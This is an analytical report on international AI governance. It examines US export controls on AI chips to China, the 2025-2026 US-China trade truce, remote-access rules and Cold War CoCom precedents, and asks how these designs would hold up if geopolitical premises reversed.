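# How AI governance proposals would fare if their geopolitical assumptions reversed

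## The proposals, their geopolitical premises and how to test them

International AI governance is the effort by states to influence who builds the most capable AI systems, and under what rules, beyond the reach of any one country's laws. There is no world authority for this, only a set of proposals, some of which are already law. Many of them focus on computer chips. Developers need huge numbers of specialised chips to train and run a *frontier model*, which is a model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The processing power of those chips is called *compute*. Unlike software, chips are physical objects that have to be made, shipped and installed, so a government can hope to count them.

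Most proposals fall into five families. *Export controls* forbid sending listed goods or technology abroad, or require a government licence to do so; the United States applies them to AI chips bound for China. Coalitions of allies and *middle powers* (states with real economic or technical weight other than the United States and China) would secure chips for their members or pool resources to build their own models. Chip tracking would let a seller or a government check where a chip is after its sale. Safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI models, can run tests together and compare methods. The most ambitious family is international agencies and agreements, including inspection bodies modelled on nuclear inspectorates, limits on frontier development and promises to report accidents.

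Which countries make advanced chips and AI models matters a good deal to all of the proposals. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the most advanced AI chips. Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, estimates in Foreign Affairs that American firms have roughly 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around 10 per cent. The machines that make chips come from a few countries. When GPT-2, a much earlier AI model, was still recent, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described a "chokehold" by firms in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan. Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. China is also the main rival developer, and it is close behind the United States. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, estimated the American lead at about six months in October 2026, according to The Harvard Crimson's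 *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026).

### Premises and reversals

A *geopolitical premise* is a belief about relations between states that must be true for a proposal to work as intended. A ban on selling AI chips to China, for example, depends on two premises that its text does not state. The US government must continue to want a weaker Chinese AI industry more than it wants whatever China might offer for lifting the ban, and the Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese governments must stop their own firms from filling the gap.

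A *reversal* is a change that makes a proposal's geopolitical premise false. It can be *engagement*, when rival states begin to cooperate on the matter at hand, *breakdown*, when they stop cooperating, or an *alliance split*, when allied states stop trusting or supplying one another. Engagement is often good news, but it can undermine a proposal designed to deny a rival something as thoroughly as breakdown can undermine one that relies on joint inspection.

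A design is *workable* if, after a reversal, it can still do its stated job or a useful second job without new negotiations. The definition excludes new negotiations because almost any arrangement looks robust if the parties can write a new one, and after a reversal they may no longer be talking to each other.

A policy can help make its own geopolitical premise false. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* opens with a role-playing exercise in Paris, where twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers acted out a crisis set in 2026. The American team blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator then told the players that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan had become more likely, which would threaten the factories that made the blockade powerful. The moderator's ruling is not evidence of how Beijing would act, but anyone designing export controls has to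 consider whether the controls could endanger the factories they rely on.

### Two years of moving premises

All three kinds of reversal turned up, at least in mild form, within 2025 and 2026.

- May 2025: after a spring of escalating tariffs, American and Chinese negotiators in Geneva agreed to start bringing them down. It was the first joint statement on trade with China in many years, according to The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures a Historic Trade Win* (2025).
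- October and November 2025: on 9 October China announced sweeping export controls on rare earths, metals that electronics makers need. Within weeks President Trump and President Xi struck a truce in South Korea. Under the terms in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), China suspended those controls and promised to buy soybeans. The United States held off higher tariffs until 10 November 2026 and suspended, for a year, a rule that extended its export restrictions on listed foreign firms to their affiliates.
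- January 2026: Trump, who wanted the United States to acquire Greenland from Denmark, threatened tariffs on eight European allies that opposed him. He withdrew the threat within the week.
- May 2026: Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the two leaders agreed to pursue a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", in the account of the law firm Mayer Brown's *Trump’s China Visit Will Likely Extend Trade Truce* (2026). Neither government would yet confirm an extension of the truce, as NPR's *The aftermath of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) noted.
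- September 2026: Xi paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The results listed in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) include an extension of the truce, a channel for AI incidents and an AI Dialogue, which Washington calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta are on the same list.
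- November 2026: China prolonged its suspension of an extra 24 per cent tariff on American goods to 10 January 2027 and kept a 10 per cent one in place, according to Yicai Global's *China Extends Trade Truce With US by Two Months* (2026). On 19 November the leaders met for an hour in Shenzhen, amid friction over US chip restrictions, the subject of a new rule that month.

The truce therefore expires on 10 January 2027 unless the two governments extend it again. Their next chance to do so in person is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said on 5 December that Xi would attend (Interfax, *Cи Цзиньпин примет участие в G20 во Флориде*, 2026).

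The suspended affiliates rule is the most revealing item for AI governance. American officials justify export controls on national security grounds, and designers of chip policy have often written as if such controls were separate from ordinary trade. In the truce, Washington temporarily gave up one of its controls on a rival as part of the same bargain as soybeans and shipping fees. The Greenland quarrel did similar damage on the allied side, because the eight countries Trump threatened included the Netherlands, whose equipment firms the chip controls depend on. Both events happened within about three months.

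The present warmth between the US and China may not last. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the September summit, though analysts valued its new working groups as a way to keep disputes small. The last extension of the truce was for two months. Much also seems to depend on Trump and Xi themselves. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", a remark that Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, set beside unresolved disputes over AI chips and a midterm defeat for Trump's party. A design therefore rests on an uncertain premise if it needs either China to be an enemy or the present warmth to last.

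### Four questions for every design

Nobody can say which reversal comes next. What can be examined is how a design is put together, and four questions get at that.

1. Whose cooperation does the design need? The answer has to include companies and allies as well as the governments that sign. It should also separate those who must consent once from those who must cooperate every day. The affiliates rule needed only an American signature to exist, but to have any effect it needed sellers around the world to find out who owned their customers.

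2. Who can stop it alone, and how fast? The US government could suspend the affiliates rule by itself, and did so within two weeks of the deal in South Korea. A treaty with a notice period gives the other parties time to prepare. A promise at a summit may give them none.

3. What remains when a sponsor leaves? The possible remains are equipment, data, staff and law. A suspended rule leaves law behind: the text stays on the books with a date for its return, and officials need not draft it again. A dialogue between diplomats may leave little except people who know each other's telephone numbers, which is not worthless.

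4. Can the same apparatus serve the opposite political purpose? China's rare-earth licensing is a neat case. Since 2023 Beijing had used licences to restrict exports of several critical minerals; in the truce it agreed to issue general licences to American users and their suppliers, which the White House described as removing those controls in practice. An office that can refuse can also approve, and can go back to refusing.

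A design can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. For example, one that a single government can end in a week may still leave behind trained inspectors or a working database. A treaty that takes years to leave may have no function once the parties stop talking.

### Earlier attempts to plan for several worlds

The idea of testing AI policy against more than one future predates this report, and its fullest recent version is *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), published in Foreign Affairs in January. Sullivan and Feldman say that confident policy arguments rest on hidden assumptions about the future, and that people who seem to disagree about policy often disagree about which future is coming.

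They ask three questions. Will AI progress reach superintelligence, a system that far outpaces humans and can improve itself, or stay "bounded and jagged", impressive at some things and poor at others? Will rivals find breakthroughs easy or hard to copy? Is China racing for the frontier, or holding back to imitate later? The two answers to each question combine to give eight possible worlds.

| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | What the United States might do |
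|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reachable | Hard | Racing | Mobilise as for the Manhattan Project; tighten export controls as far as it can enforce them |
| 2 | Reachable | Hard | Not racing | Guard its lead, slow down for safety, share access with allies selectively |
| 3 | Reachable | Easy | Racing | Build up defences; seek global cooperation against spread to rogue states |
| 4 | Reachable | Easy | Not racing | Use a short period alone at the frontier to strengthen safeguards |
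| 5 | Out of reach | Hard | Racing | Fund long-term research and industry; keep export controls that do not hinder its own sales abroad |
| 6 | Out of reach | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and broad prosperity; welcome partners |
| 7 | Out of reach | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems abroad fast, perhaps by opening up safe versions |
| 8 | Out of reach | Easy | Not racing | Compete to become the default supplier, as in 5G telephone networks |

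A policy that helps in one world can be useless or harmful in another. Export controls are close to essential in World 1. In World 3 they become almost useless if China has its own chips, but they still gain time if its firms catch up by theft or by *distillation* (training a weaker model to imitate a stronger one). In extreme versions of World 7 they could even hurt the United States. Sullivan and Feldman suggest that officials choose the world they think most likely, test each policy there, and then hedge against the most dangerous worlds. To guide the hedging, they sort policies into those that work in several worlds, those that a government can undo if the forecast changes, and those that would do damage if the forecast was wrong.

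That sorting is similar to the four questions, but the eight worlds are less useful for studying reversals. Two of the three axes concern technology, and the third varies only whether China is a fast rival or a patient one. Cooperation with Beijing appears as a policy Washington might try, chiefly through a mutual restraint agreement, which Sullivan and Feldman expect to be fragile in World 1 and somewhat more viable in World 3. The United States keeps its allies in all eight worlds, though a reader in Copenhagen might have wanted some in which it does not.

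Other exercises leave similar gaps. CSET's early article sketched four worlds, defined by which of the United States and China led in hardware and which led in software and talent. In its "OECD world", the United States and its allies jointly control chip supply, but in no scenario does the United States split from its allies. Anthropic, an American AI company with an obvious stake in the matter, offers two scenarios for 2028 that differ in whether the United States defends its compute advantage. The company thinks engagement with China on safety is most likely to succeed if it does, which is a contested geopolitical premise. Singer (2026), in *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, criticises both the camp that wants full treaties now and the camp that expects progress only from a desperate China.

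*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026 by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, treated politics separately from technology. More than 350 experts scored how coherent AI governance would be in 2035, from zero to one hundred. They broadly agreed that it would stay fragmented, with over 80 per cent answering below fifty and a median of 29. They split on technology, with 46 per cent expecting two or three actors at the frontier and 54 per cent expecting dozens. The experts answered before the Washington summit, and a low score for coherence does not show which arrangements would fall apart first.

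### Limits of the method

History can help with that last question, since embargoes, inspectorates and arms treaties have all been through reversals. But people choose which precedents to cite, and they remember the treaty that collapsed or the hotline that mattered and forget the committee that met every spring for thirty years. If four out of six chosen precedents survived a reversal, we therefore cannot infer the odds for a seventh. Precedents can still show that an outcome is possible and how it came about, including who withdrew, who kept control and what the staff did next.

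People can also draw opposite lessons from the same precedent. CSET's article begins with the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority with powers of inspection, and uses it to argue for planning early. The plan failed because of tensions with the Soviet Union, so a sceptic could also cite it to argue that such planning is futile. CSET acknowledges that historical analogies have limits and gives a good reason for caution. The American and Chinese economies are intertwined in ways the American and Soviet economies never were. That could make a rupture less likely, but it also gives each side more to withhold, as the rare-earth controls showed.

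Survival can also mislead, because a design can survive by doing little. Turbov (2026), in *Beyond the AI arms race*, argues that negotiated frameworks can collapse when relations sour, while priorities on which institutions converge independently tend to last. The argument draws on 1,041 policy documents, in which bodies as different as NATO and the African Union share aims such as accountability and data protection. It is plausible that these shared aims would last, but agreeing that AI decisions should be open to challenge requires very little of a government and stops nobody from training a dangerous model. No one has a reason to leave an arrangement that requires nothing of them, so a workable design must have a function and still perform it after its geopolitical assumptions reverse.

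Finally, a design can fail for technical reasons even if its political assumptions hold. If Chinese firms learn to match American models with far less compute, a chip ban will no longer serve its purpose, even if alliances and rivalries haven't changed. Singer similarly warns that agreements covering only what the two governments can accept today may be obsolete by the time they are needed.

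## US export controls on AI chips for China

The suspended affiliates rule is part of a much larger set of US export controls. Since October 2022, the United States has tried to keep Chinese companies from getting the compute they need to develop and run frontier models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules and grants or refuses licences. These controls are the easiest of the designs to study because BIS has enforced them for four years and changed its policy more than once in that time.

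### How the controls work

Whether a chip falls under the strictest controls depends mainly on its *total processing performance*, or TPP. This is the number of trillions of operations the chip can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The main threshold for restricting data-centre chips is a TPP of 4,800. Nvidia's H200 performs roughly 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800.

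Exporting a chip above the threshold to China requires a licence, and whether BIS grants one depends largely on its review policy. Under a *presumption of denial*, BIS refuses unless the applicant can show a very good reason, while under *case-by-case review* it weighs each application on its merits. The US government can therefore allow or block sales of a particular chip to China without changing the list of controlled goods.

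Most advanced chips are made in Taiwan, so a law that covered only shipments from the United States would miss them. The *foreign direct product rule* therefore extends US jurisdiction to goods that foreign firms make with American technology, software or equipment. For advanced chips, it applies to destinations worldwide. The United States also keeps an Entity List of foreign firms that suppliers anywhere may not serve without a licence.

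*US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the US-based International Center for Law & Economics, dates the main steps under President Biden to October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024. The first rule restricted chips based on both their processing power and the speed at which they exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. The US Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the connection test a year later, and Nvidia then designed the H20, with a total processing performance of 2,368. The December 2024 rules extended the controls to the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

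In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, exports to the first two tiers would be exempt or likely to be approved, while exports to the third, which included China, would face a presumption of denial. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

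### The premises

The controls are based first on the belief that China will remain a rival. If the United States expected to be on good terms with China in five years, it would have little reason to give up the chip sales.

Export controls also rest on the assumption that the American lead in AI is worth protecting. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats them as half of a strategy in which the United States restricts China's supply of compute while building up its own and its partners'. The planners it describes believe that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human abilities, could dominate for a century. If AI's benefits instead come slowly and spread easily, a lead of a few months is worth much less.

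China must also be unable to replace the chips soon. According to figures published by the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, China's leading designer, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Those figures compare single chips, and a country can partly make up for weak chips by using more of them. Tao (2026) reported in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article for the state-run Global Times, that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, raised its monthly capacity by about a tenth in the year to September 2026. But that figure covers chips of every kind, and a Chinese analyst in the same article called the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, a remaining bottleneck.

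Finally, Washington must hold its line. This premise failed within months of the change of administration.

### Three reversals by Washington

The H20 was the first chip to go from legal to restricted and back. In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, although Nvidia had designed the chip not to require one. Nvidia reported a $5.5 billion charge, and ITIF (2025), a think tank that promotes technology industries, argued that the effective ban went too far. In July the administration changed its mind and promised licences. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the decision to a deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China.

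The policy changed abruptly. In March 2025, when the administration asked for advice on its AI strategy, no major technology company dared to suggest that China should get leading American hardware, according to Phenomenal World (2025). Former officials from Trump's first administration wrote to Lutnick calling the new policy a "strategic misstep".

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the TPP of the H20, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent. On 15 January 2026 BIS (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the conditions include proof that American customers have enough chips, testing by a third party in the United States, and checks on who the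 buyers are and who can use the chips remotely. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, remained well above the limit.

BIS said the change was needed to maintain American "technological superiority", much the same reason officials had given for withholding such chips. Their view of how to stay ahead had changed, and the licensing system allowed them to act on the new view.

Permission to sell has not led to steady trade. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on Bloomberg's reporting, states that Nvidia has stopped selling H200s under licence. Analysts quoted by Tao expected that Chinese companies that had planned to run their models on H200s would revise those plans, and that some would turn to domestic chips sooner.

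Suspending the affiliates rule was a different sort of concession. Firms on the Entity List could often buy through unlisted subsidiaries until 29 September 2025, when BIS applied the same restrictions to any company in which listed firms held at least half the shares. China's rare-earth controls followed ten days later. The truce suspended both measures, after the American rule had been in force for six weeks. The general licences that Beijing promised covered gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite as well as rare earths, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

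The suspension is still in force. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), issued without prior public comment, moved its end date from 9 November 2026 to 10 January 2027. On the same day, China extended its suspension of new rare earth controls by two months, as AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reported. It did the same for its suspension of export controls on 16 American firms, a decision that Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) linked to the eighth round of trade talks between the two governments.

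### The rule of November 2026

The next large change was in the opposite direction. Chinese companies had always been able to rent chips legally instead of importing them, through *remote access*, in which the customer sends work over the internet to a data centre in another country. BIS concluded in January 2009 that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity in this way, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A Chinese developer could therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips that Nvidia was not allowed to export to China.

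The fullest account of the new rule, which took effect on 19 November, is Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total, or about 760 H200s, which is very little for a developer of frontier models. A company also counts as Chinese if its ultimate parent is Chinese, so the rule covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore.

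Several details of the rule close obvious loopholes. Operators must count together any data centres that share work over a network. The rule also applies to a data centre that begins serving Chinese customers later, even if its owner played no part in the original purchase. It covers American chips built into a mostly foreign machine. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

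The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for companies headquartered in the United States. BIS cited the risk that buyers there would pass chips on.

The remaining part concerns *foundries*, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. A foundry must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless someone shows otherwise. If the designer is not on an approved list, the rule allows fewer ways to rebut that presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based. Without such a check, a Chinese firm could order its own AI chips from a Taiwanese factory by describing them as something else.

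Morrison Foerster also points out that BIS finally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers, but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule.

In early November, leaks drew attention to Megaspeed, a Singapore firm suspected of supplying Nvidia compute to Chinese customers, and to a relationship between one of its former executives and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Huang resigned, and Nvidia reinstated him later that month. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by the American research firm Rhodium Group, cites reports that the Commerce Department had paused its Megaspeed investigation after Nvidia's general counsel contacted BIS. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council, not the Commerce Department, had directed and written the new rule.

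BIS released the rule just before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, and it took effect the day they met. China's commerce ministry objected on 17 November. A week later it extended its suspension of a ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, this time to 27 January 2027 (Xinhua, *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export*, 2026). The biggest tightening of chip controls in Trump's second term therefore did not end the minerals truce, at least in the first weeks. Beijing may consider the loss of rented compute tolerable, or it may be waiting until January to respond.

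### Congress tries to fix the line

Many in Congress no longer trust the executive branch to maintain the export controls on its own. The AI Overwatch Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would write some of them into statute. According to Faisal's summary, it would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would also cover remote access.

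Senator Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence authorisation act in July 2026 (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). Two other bills are advancing alongside it: the Chip Security Act, which covers tracking chips after sale, and the MATCH Act, which covers chipmaking equipment. China denounced all three that month (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). By October, the full House had passed its defence bill and the Senate version had cleared the Armed Services Committee (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*, 2026).

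Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last one the measures needed before they could be added to the merged defence bill. Congress had not yet voted on that bill by 5 December, and its terms could still change. A similar attempt failed in 2025, when Nvidia lobbied against an earlier chip measure with White House backing and negotiators dropped it.

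Scott gave his support on the day his committee questioned Huang. Huang conceded at the hearing that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). The committee also authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked why the government had let Nvidia put profit ahead of security (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). The Democrats had just won both houses of Congress, so the pressure is unlikely to ease in January.

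### Two scenarios to 2030

Rhodium Group's comparison of two policies helps show how much difference a firm line would make. It compares their effect on the *compute gap*, the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad.

In the transactional scenario, Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent compute from the large US cloud providers. In the enforcement scenario, the administration and Congress close off remote access, block chip smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Each scenario has two endings, depending on whether Chinese factories succeed in making AI chips in large numbers.

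| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output stays weak | Gap in 2030 if Chinese chip output grows strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times, up from 6 | 17 times | 5 times |

If enforcement raises the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 from 6 to 12, and the American total stays the same, it must remove about half of the compute that Chinese firms would otherwise have. Roughly half of China's compute that year would therefore depend on smuggling, foreign rental and licensed sales that Washington could in principle stop.

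Chinese output matters far more by 2030. Under strict enforcement, a successful expansion of Chinese chipmaking narrows the American lead in compute from 17 times to 5, which lifts China from about 6 per cent of the US level to 20 per cent. Under the transactional policy, the lead narrows from 5 times to 3, which lifts China from 20 per cent to 33 per cent. The gain is about the same size in both cases, but it more than triples China's compute under strict enforcement and adds two thirds under the transactional policy. Expansion has a larger proportional effect under strict enforcement because China cannot get American chips and must make nearly all of its own. These figures are rough because the published ratios are round numbers.

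Strict enforcement with strong Chinese output and deal-making with weak Chinese output both end at 5 times. If the controls themselves caused Chinese factories to succeed, Washington could do everything the hawks ask and still get the result the doves would have reached with less effort. Rhodium Group treат Chinese output as an uncertainty within each scenario, so their figures do not show how much American policy changes the odds of each outcome, which is the main point on which hawks and doves disagree.

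Rhodium Group thinks a muddled policy is more likely than either scenario, because fear of Chinese retaliation and the changing influence of Trump's advisers will stop the administration from committing fully either way. It also thinks both policies require Washington to stop smuggling and unregulated rental, since the US cannot use access to chips as leverage if China can get them anyway.

### Slowing China or keeping it dependent

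The best argument for strict controls may be the safety argument made by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. AI developers already use their models to help build the next ones. With full *recursive self-improvement*, models would build their successors without human help, and a developer would want time to examine each model before letting it build another. The developer can take that time only if no competitor overtakes it meanwhile. In Rhodium Group's paraphrase, the United States can pace its own development only if something slows China in parallel. If Sullivan's estimate of a six-month lead is right, American developers have a few months to use for caution. Controls that leave them with more compute and China with less should extend that time.

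Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms expert, gave the argument some support when he told Tao that the gap between the best American and Chinese models "could persist for quite some time", and mentioned the high cost of large training clusters. But a lead depends on more than compute. The Cipher Brief recounts that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI's o1 model in early 2025 without the restricted chips. A longer lead would also allow, but not require, American companies to slow down. They are racing each other as well as China, and might use the extra months to go faster.

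Huang argues that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips and software have less reason to buy Huawei's, which deprives Huawei of the customers it needs to improve. Sales abroad also fund research at home, and ITIF argues that the American market alone is too small to support globally competitive chip firms. A government can also threaten to cut off supply only while sales continue. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang was more cautious, saying that the world's AI should run on American technology and that America should get the best chips first and in the greatest number. Nvidia's stance may be shifting too. Faisal quotes Banks complaining that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and was now in favour.

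Selling chips to China creates dependence only if China is willing to keep buying them, and Beijing is trying to do without American chips. Nvidia has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it still sold $2.4 billion worth of less advanced chips there in the latest quarter. If Beijing will pursue self-reliance whatever Washington does, sales will not create much lasting dependence. Controls will also do little to speed up Chinese chipmaking in that case, which weakens the standard objection to them. The remaining consideration is how much compute China has over the next three or four years.

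ICLE traces the whole policy debate to a disagreement about timelines, which seems right. If full recursive self-improvement is close and gives a decisive advantage, the doubling of the compute gap in 2027 matters enormously and the figures for 2030 hardly matter. If AI improves gradually for decades, China's chip industry in 2030 and after matters most, and a policy that strengthened it would have been a mistake. The Asia Society records another complaint from critics, that wide controls bring costs without clearly defined or measurable security gains, though both sides can at least measure the compute gap.

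### Controls as bargaining chips

The affiliates rule raises the more awkward question of whether a government can trade away a security control without making its other controls less believable. The rival has to believe that breaking the bargain will bring the control back. Allies and companies have to believe that the control really serves security, because they accept lost sales and extra paperwork on that understanding.

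The affiliates trade has gone fairly well with the first audience. The US suspension and China's waivers all have end dates, and the US rule returns automatically when its suspension ends. Both sides have renewed for the same short period, so neither has to trust the other much. Washington's overall gain is less clear. It suspended a rule that was six weeks old, while China suspended controls it had announced in October, after that rule, and relaxed mineral restrictions dating from 2023. It is hard to know whether the American rule provoked the October controls or only gave Beijing an occasion to announce them, but a government that creates controls in order to trade them should expect its rival to do the same.

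The chip sales were worse bargains by this test. Lutnick linked the H20 sales to magnets, but the published terms for the H200 include a payment to the US government and no concession from Beijing. The payment gives the government a financial interest in sales it may later need to stop. An ally could also reasonably ask why its firms should give up Chinese customers while Washington takes a share of Nvidia's sales there. The Cipher Brief reports critics' fear that American companies are financing the Chinese AI meant to replace them.

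Even if BIS reinstates a suspended rule, it cannot recall H200s that have already reached Chinese data centres, where they will work for years. A negotiator who wants to trade chip controls should therefore prefer concessions that expire or that Washington can interrupt, such as rented access to chips in data centres outside China. This favours the cloud arrangement in Rhodium's transactional scenario, whatever its effect on the gap.

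The AI Overwatch Act would also change the bargaining. If it forbids Blackwell sales for 18 months, the threat to withhold the chips becomes fully believable, but Trump can no longer offer them to Xi in a deal. People who think the administration gets too little in return for the chips will like that. Those who hope for a serious AI safety agreement with China should be less sure, since access to compute is one of the few things Beijing might accept inspections to get.

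### How the controls fare under each reversal

Engagement removes much of the controls' stated purpose, as the H20 and H200 decisions showed. The US government can loosen the controls on its own, but trade also requires Nvidia to sell and Beijing to let its companies buy. Either government can stop the trade within days or weeks. The thresholds, the licensing staff and the suspended rule would all still exist, but the US would have lost whatever advantage the exported chips gave China. BIS already attaches testing, customer checks and limits on remote use to H200 licences, and it could use similar conditions to ration compute under an agreement with China. Agreeing on the ration would take new negotiations, so the controls are only partly workable here.

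The US export controls were designed for a breakdown in relations with China and work best in one, since they need no Chinese cooperation. If the truce ends on 10 January, the affiliates rule comes back into force. Beijing cannot cancel the American controls, but it can raise their economic cost by reinstating its own suspended controls on rare earths and gallium. A conflict over Taiwan would also endanger the factories on which the American lead depends. The controls would keep their current purpose and remain workable until Chinese output caught up, which, on Rhodium's figures, could be well under way or barely begun by 2030.

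The effect of an alliance split is harder to judge. Nvidia and its American competitors would remain under US law, so no ally could end the chip controls alone. But the November rule depends on continuing checks by foreign companies. Foundries in Taiwan have to investigate their customers, and data-centre operators in Malaysia have to find out who owns their tenants. An unfriendly government could quietly let those checks lapse, or forbid its firms to comply, as the European Union did over American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. Washington could then rely only on its jurisdiction over American designers and on foreign firms' fear of losing American technology. It could also use the same licence requirements against former allies. The AI Diffusion Rule ranked allies by tier before Trump took office, and since 19 November Brazilian companies have needed Washington's permission to buy advanced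 AI chips.

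## How earlier technology embargoes changed when relations with China changed

The United States has controlled technology sales to China in some form since 1950. In that time the two countries have fought in Korea, worked together against the Soviet Union and become rivals again. Three of the older controls are similar enough to those on AI chips to serve as tests: the embargo lists that Western allies kept during the Cold War, the rules on commercial satellites, and the limits on fast computers.

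### CoCom and the China list

The United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep strategic goods from communist countries. It began work in Paris on 1 January 1950. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a chapter of a 1979 study of East-West trade, describes it as probably no more than a gentlemen's agreement. CoCom had no treaty and no enforcement power, so each government had to apply the agreed controls by licensing its own firms' exports.

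CoCom kept three lists, covering munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with possible military uses, such as computers and jet engines. Most of the arguments were about the industrial list. Members needed an exception to sell its most sensitive items. They could sell a second group in limited quantities, and a third if they kept track of how the buyer used the items. Delegates met weekly to consider exceptions, and every decision had to be unanimous, so a single objection could block a sale or keep an item on the list.

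The allies drew up the lists with the Soviet bloc in mind but extended them to China within months. According to ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for a Constrained America*, CoCom covered China by June 1950, and the United States had imposed its own complete embargo by December. During the Korean War, the allies set up a separate China Committee, whose list for China was longer than the list for the Soviet Union. Officials called this gap the "China differential". It grew after the war, when CoCom cut the Soviet list from 265 items to 170 in 1954 without a matching cut for China.

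By then the allies had less reason to go along with Washington. Bown (2023), in *The Return of Export Controls*, links their early compliance to their dependence on American aid. In 1949 Western Europe received $6.3 billion in American aid, while its trade with Eastern Europe was worth $1.8 billion. By 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid.

The allies first loosened their embargo on China by granting exceptions. Kalijarvi (1957) reported in *Memorandum From the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Economic Affairs* that the value of these exceptions rose from $3 million in 1954 to $79 million in 1956. According to the CIA's *The Economic Importance of the Abolition of Multilateral Differential Trade Controls* (1957), under the most popular procedure a government only had to tell the others after the sale. The CIA also noted that China was withholding coal and iron ore from Japan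 to make it drop the controls, much as Beijing has since used rare earths as leverage.

In May 1957 France proposed ending the differential, which made the embargo on China stricter than the one on the Soviet bloc, within a year. The United States offered a shorter China list with tighter controls on what remained, and later backed a compromise, but Britain, Denmark, Norway and Portugal rejected it. On 30 May the British foreign secretary, Selwyn Lloyd, told Parliament that Britain would now use the same lists for China and the Soviet bloc (Hansard 1957). He expected most of the other countries in the embargo to follow Britain, and the differential ended that year.

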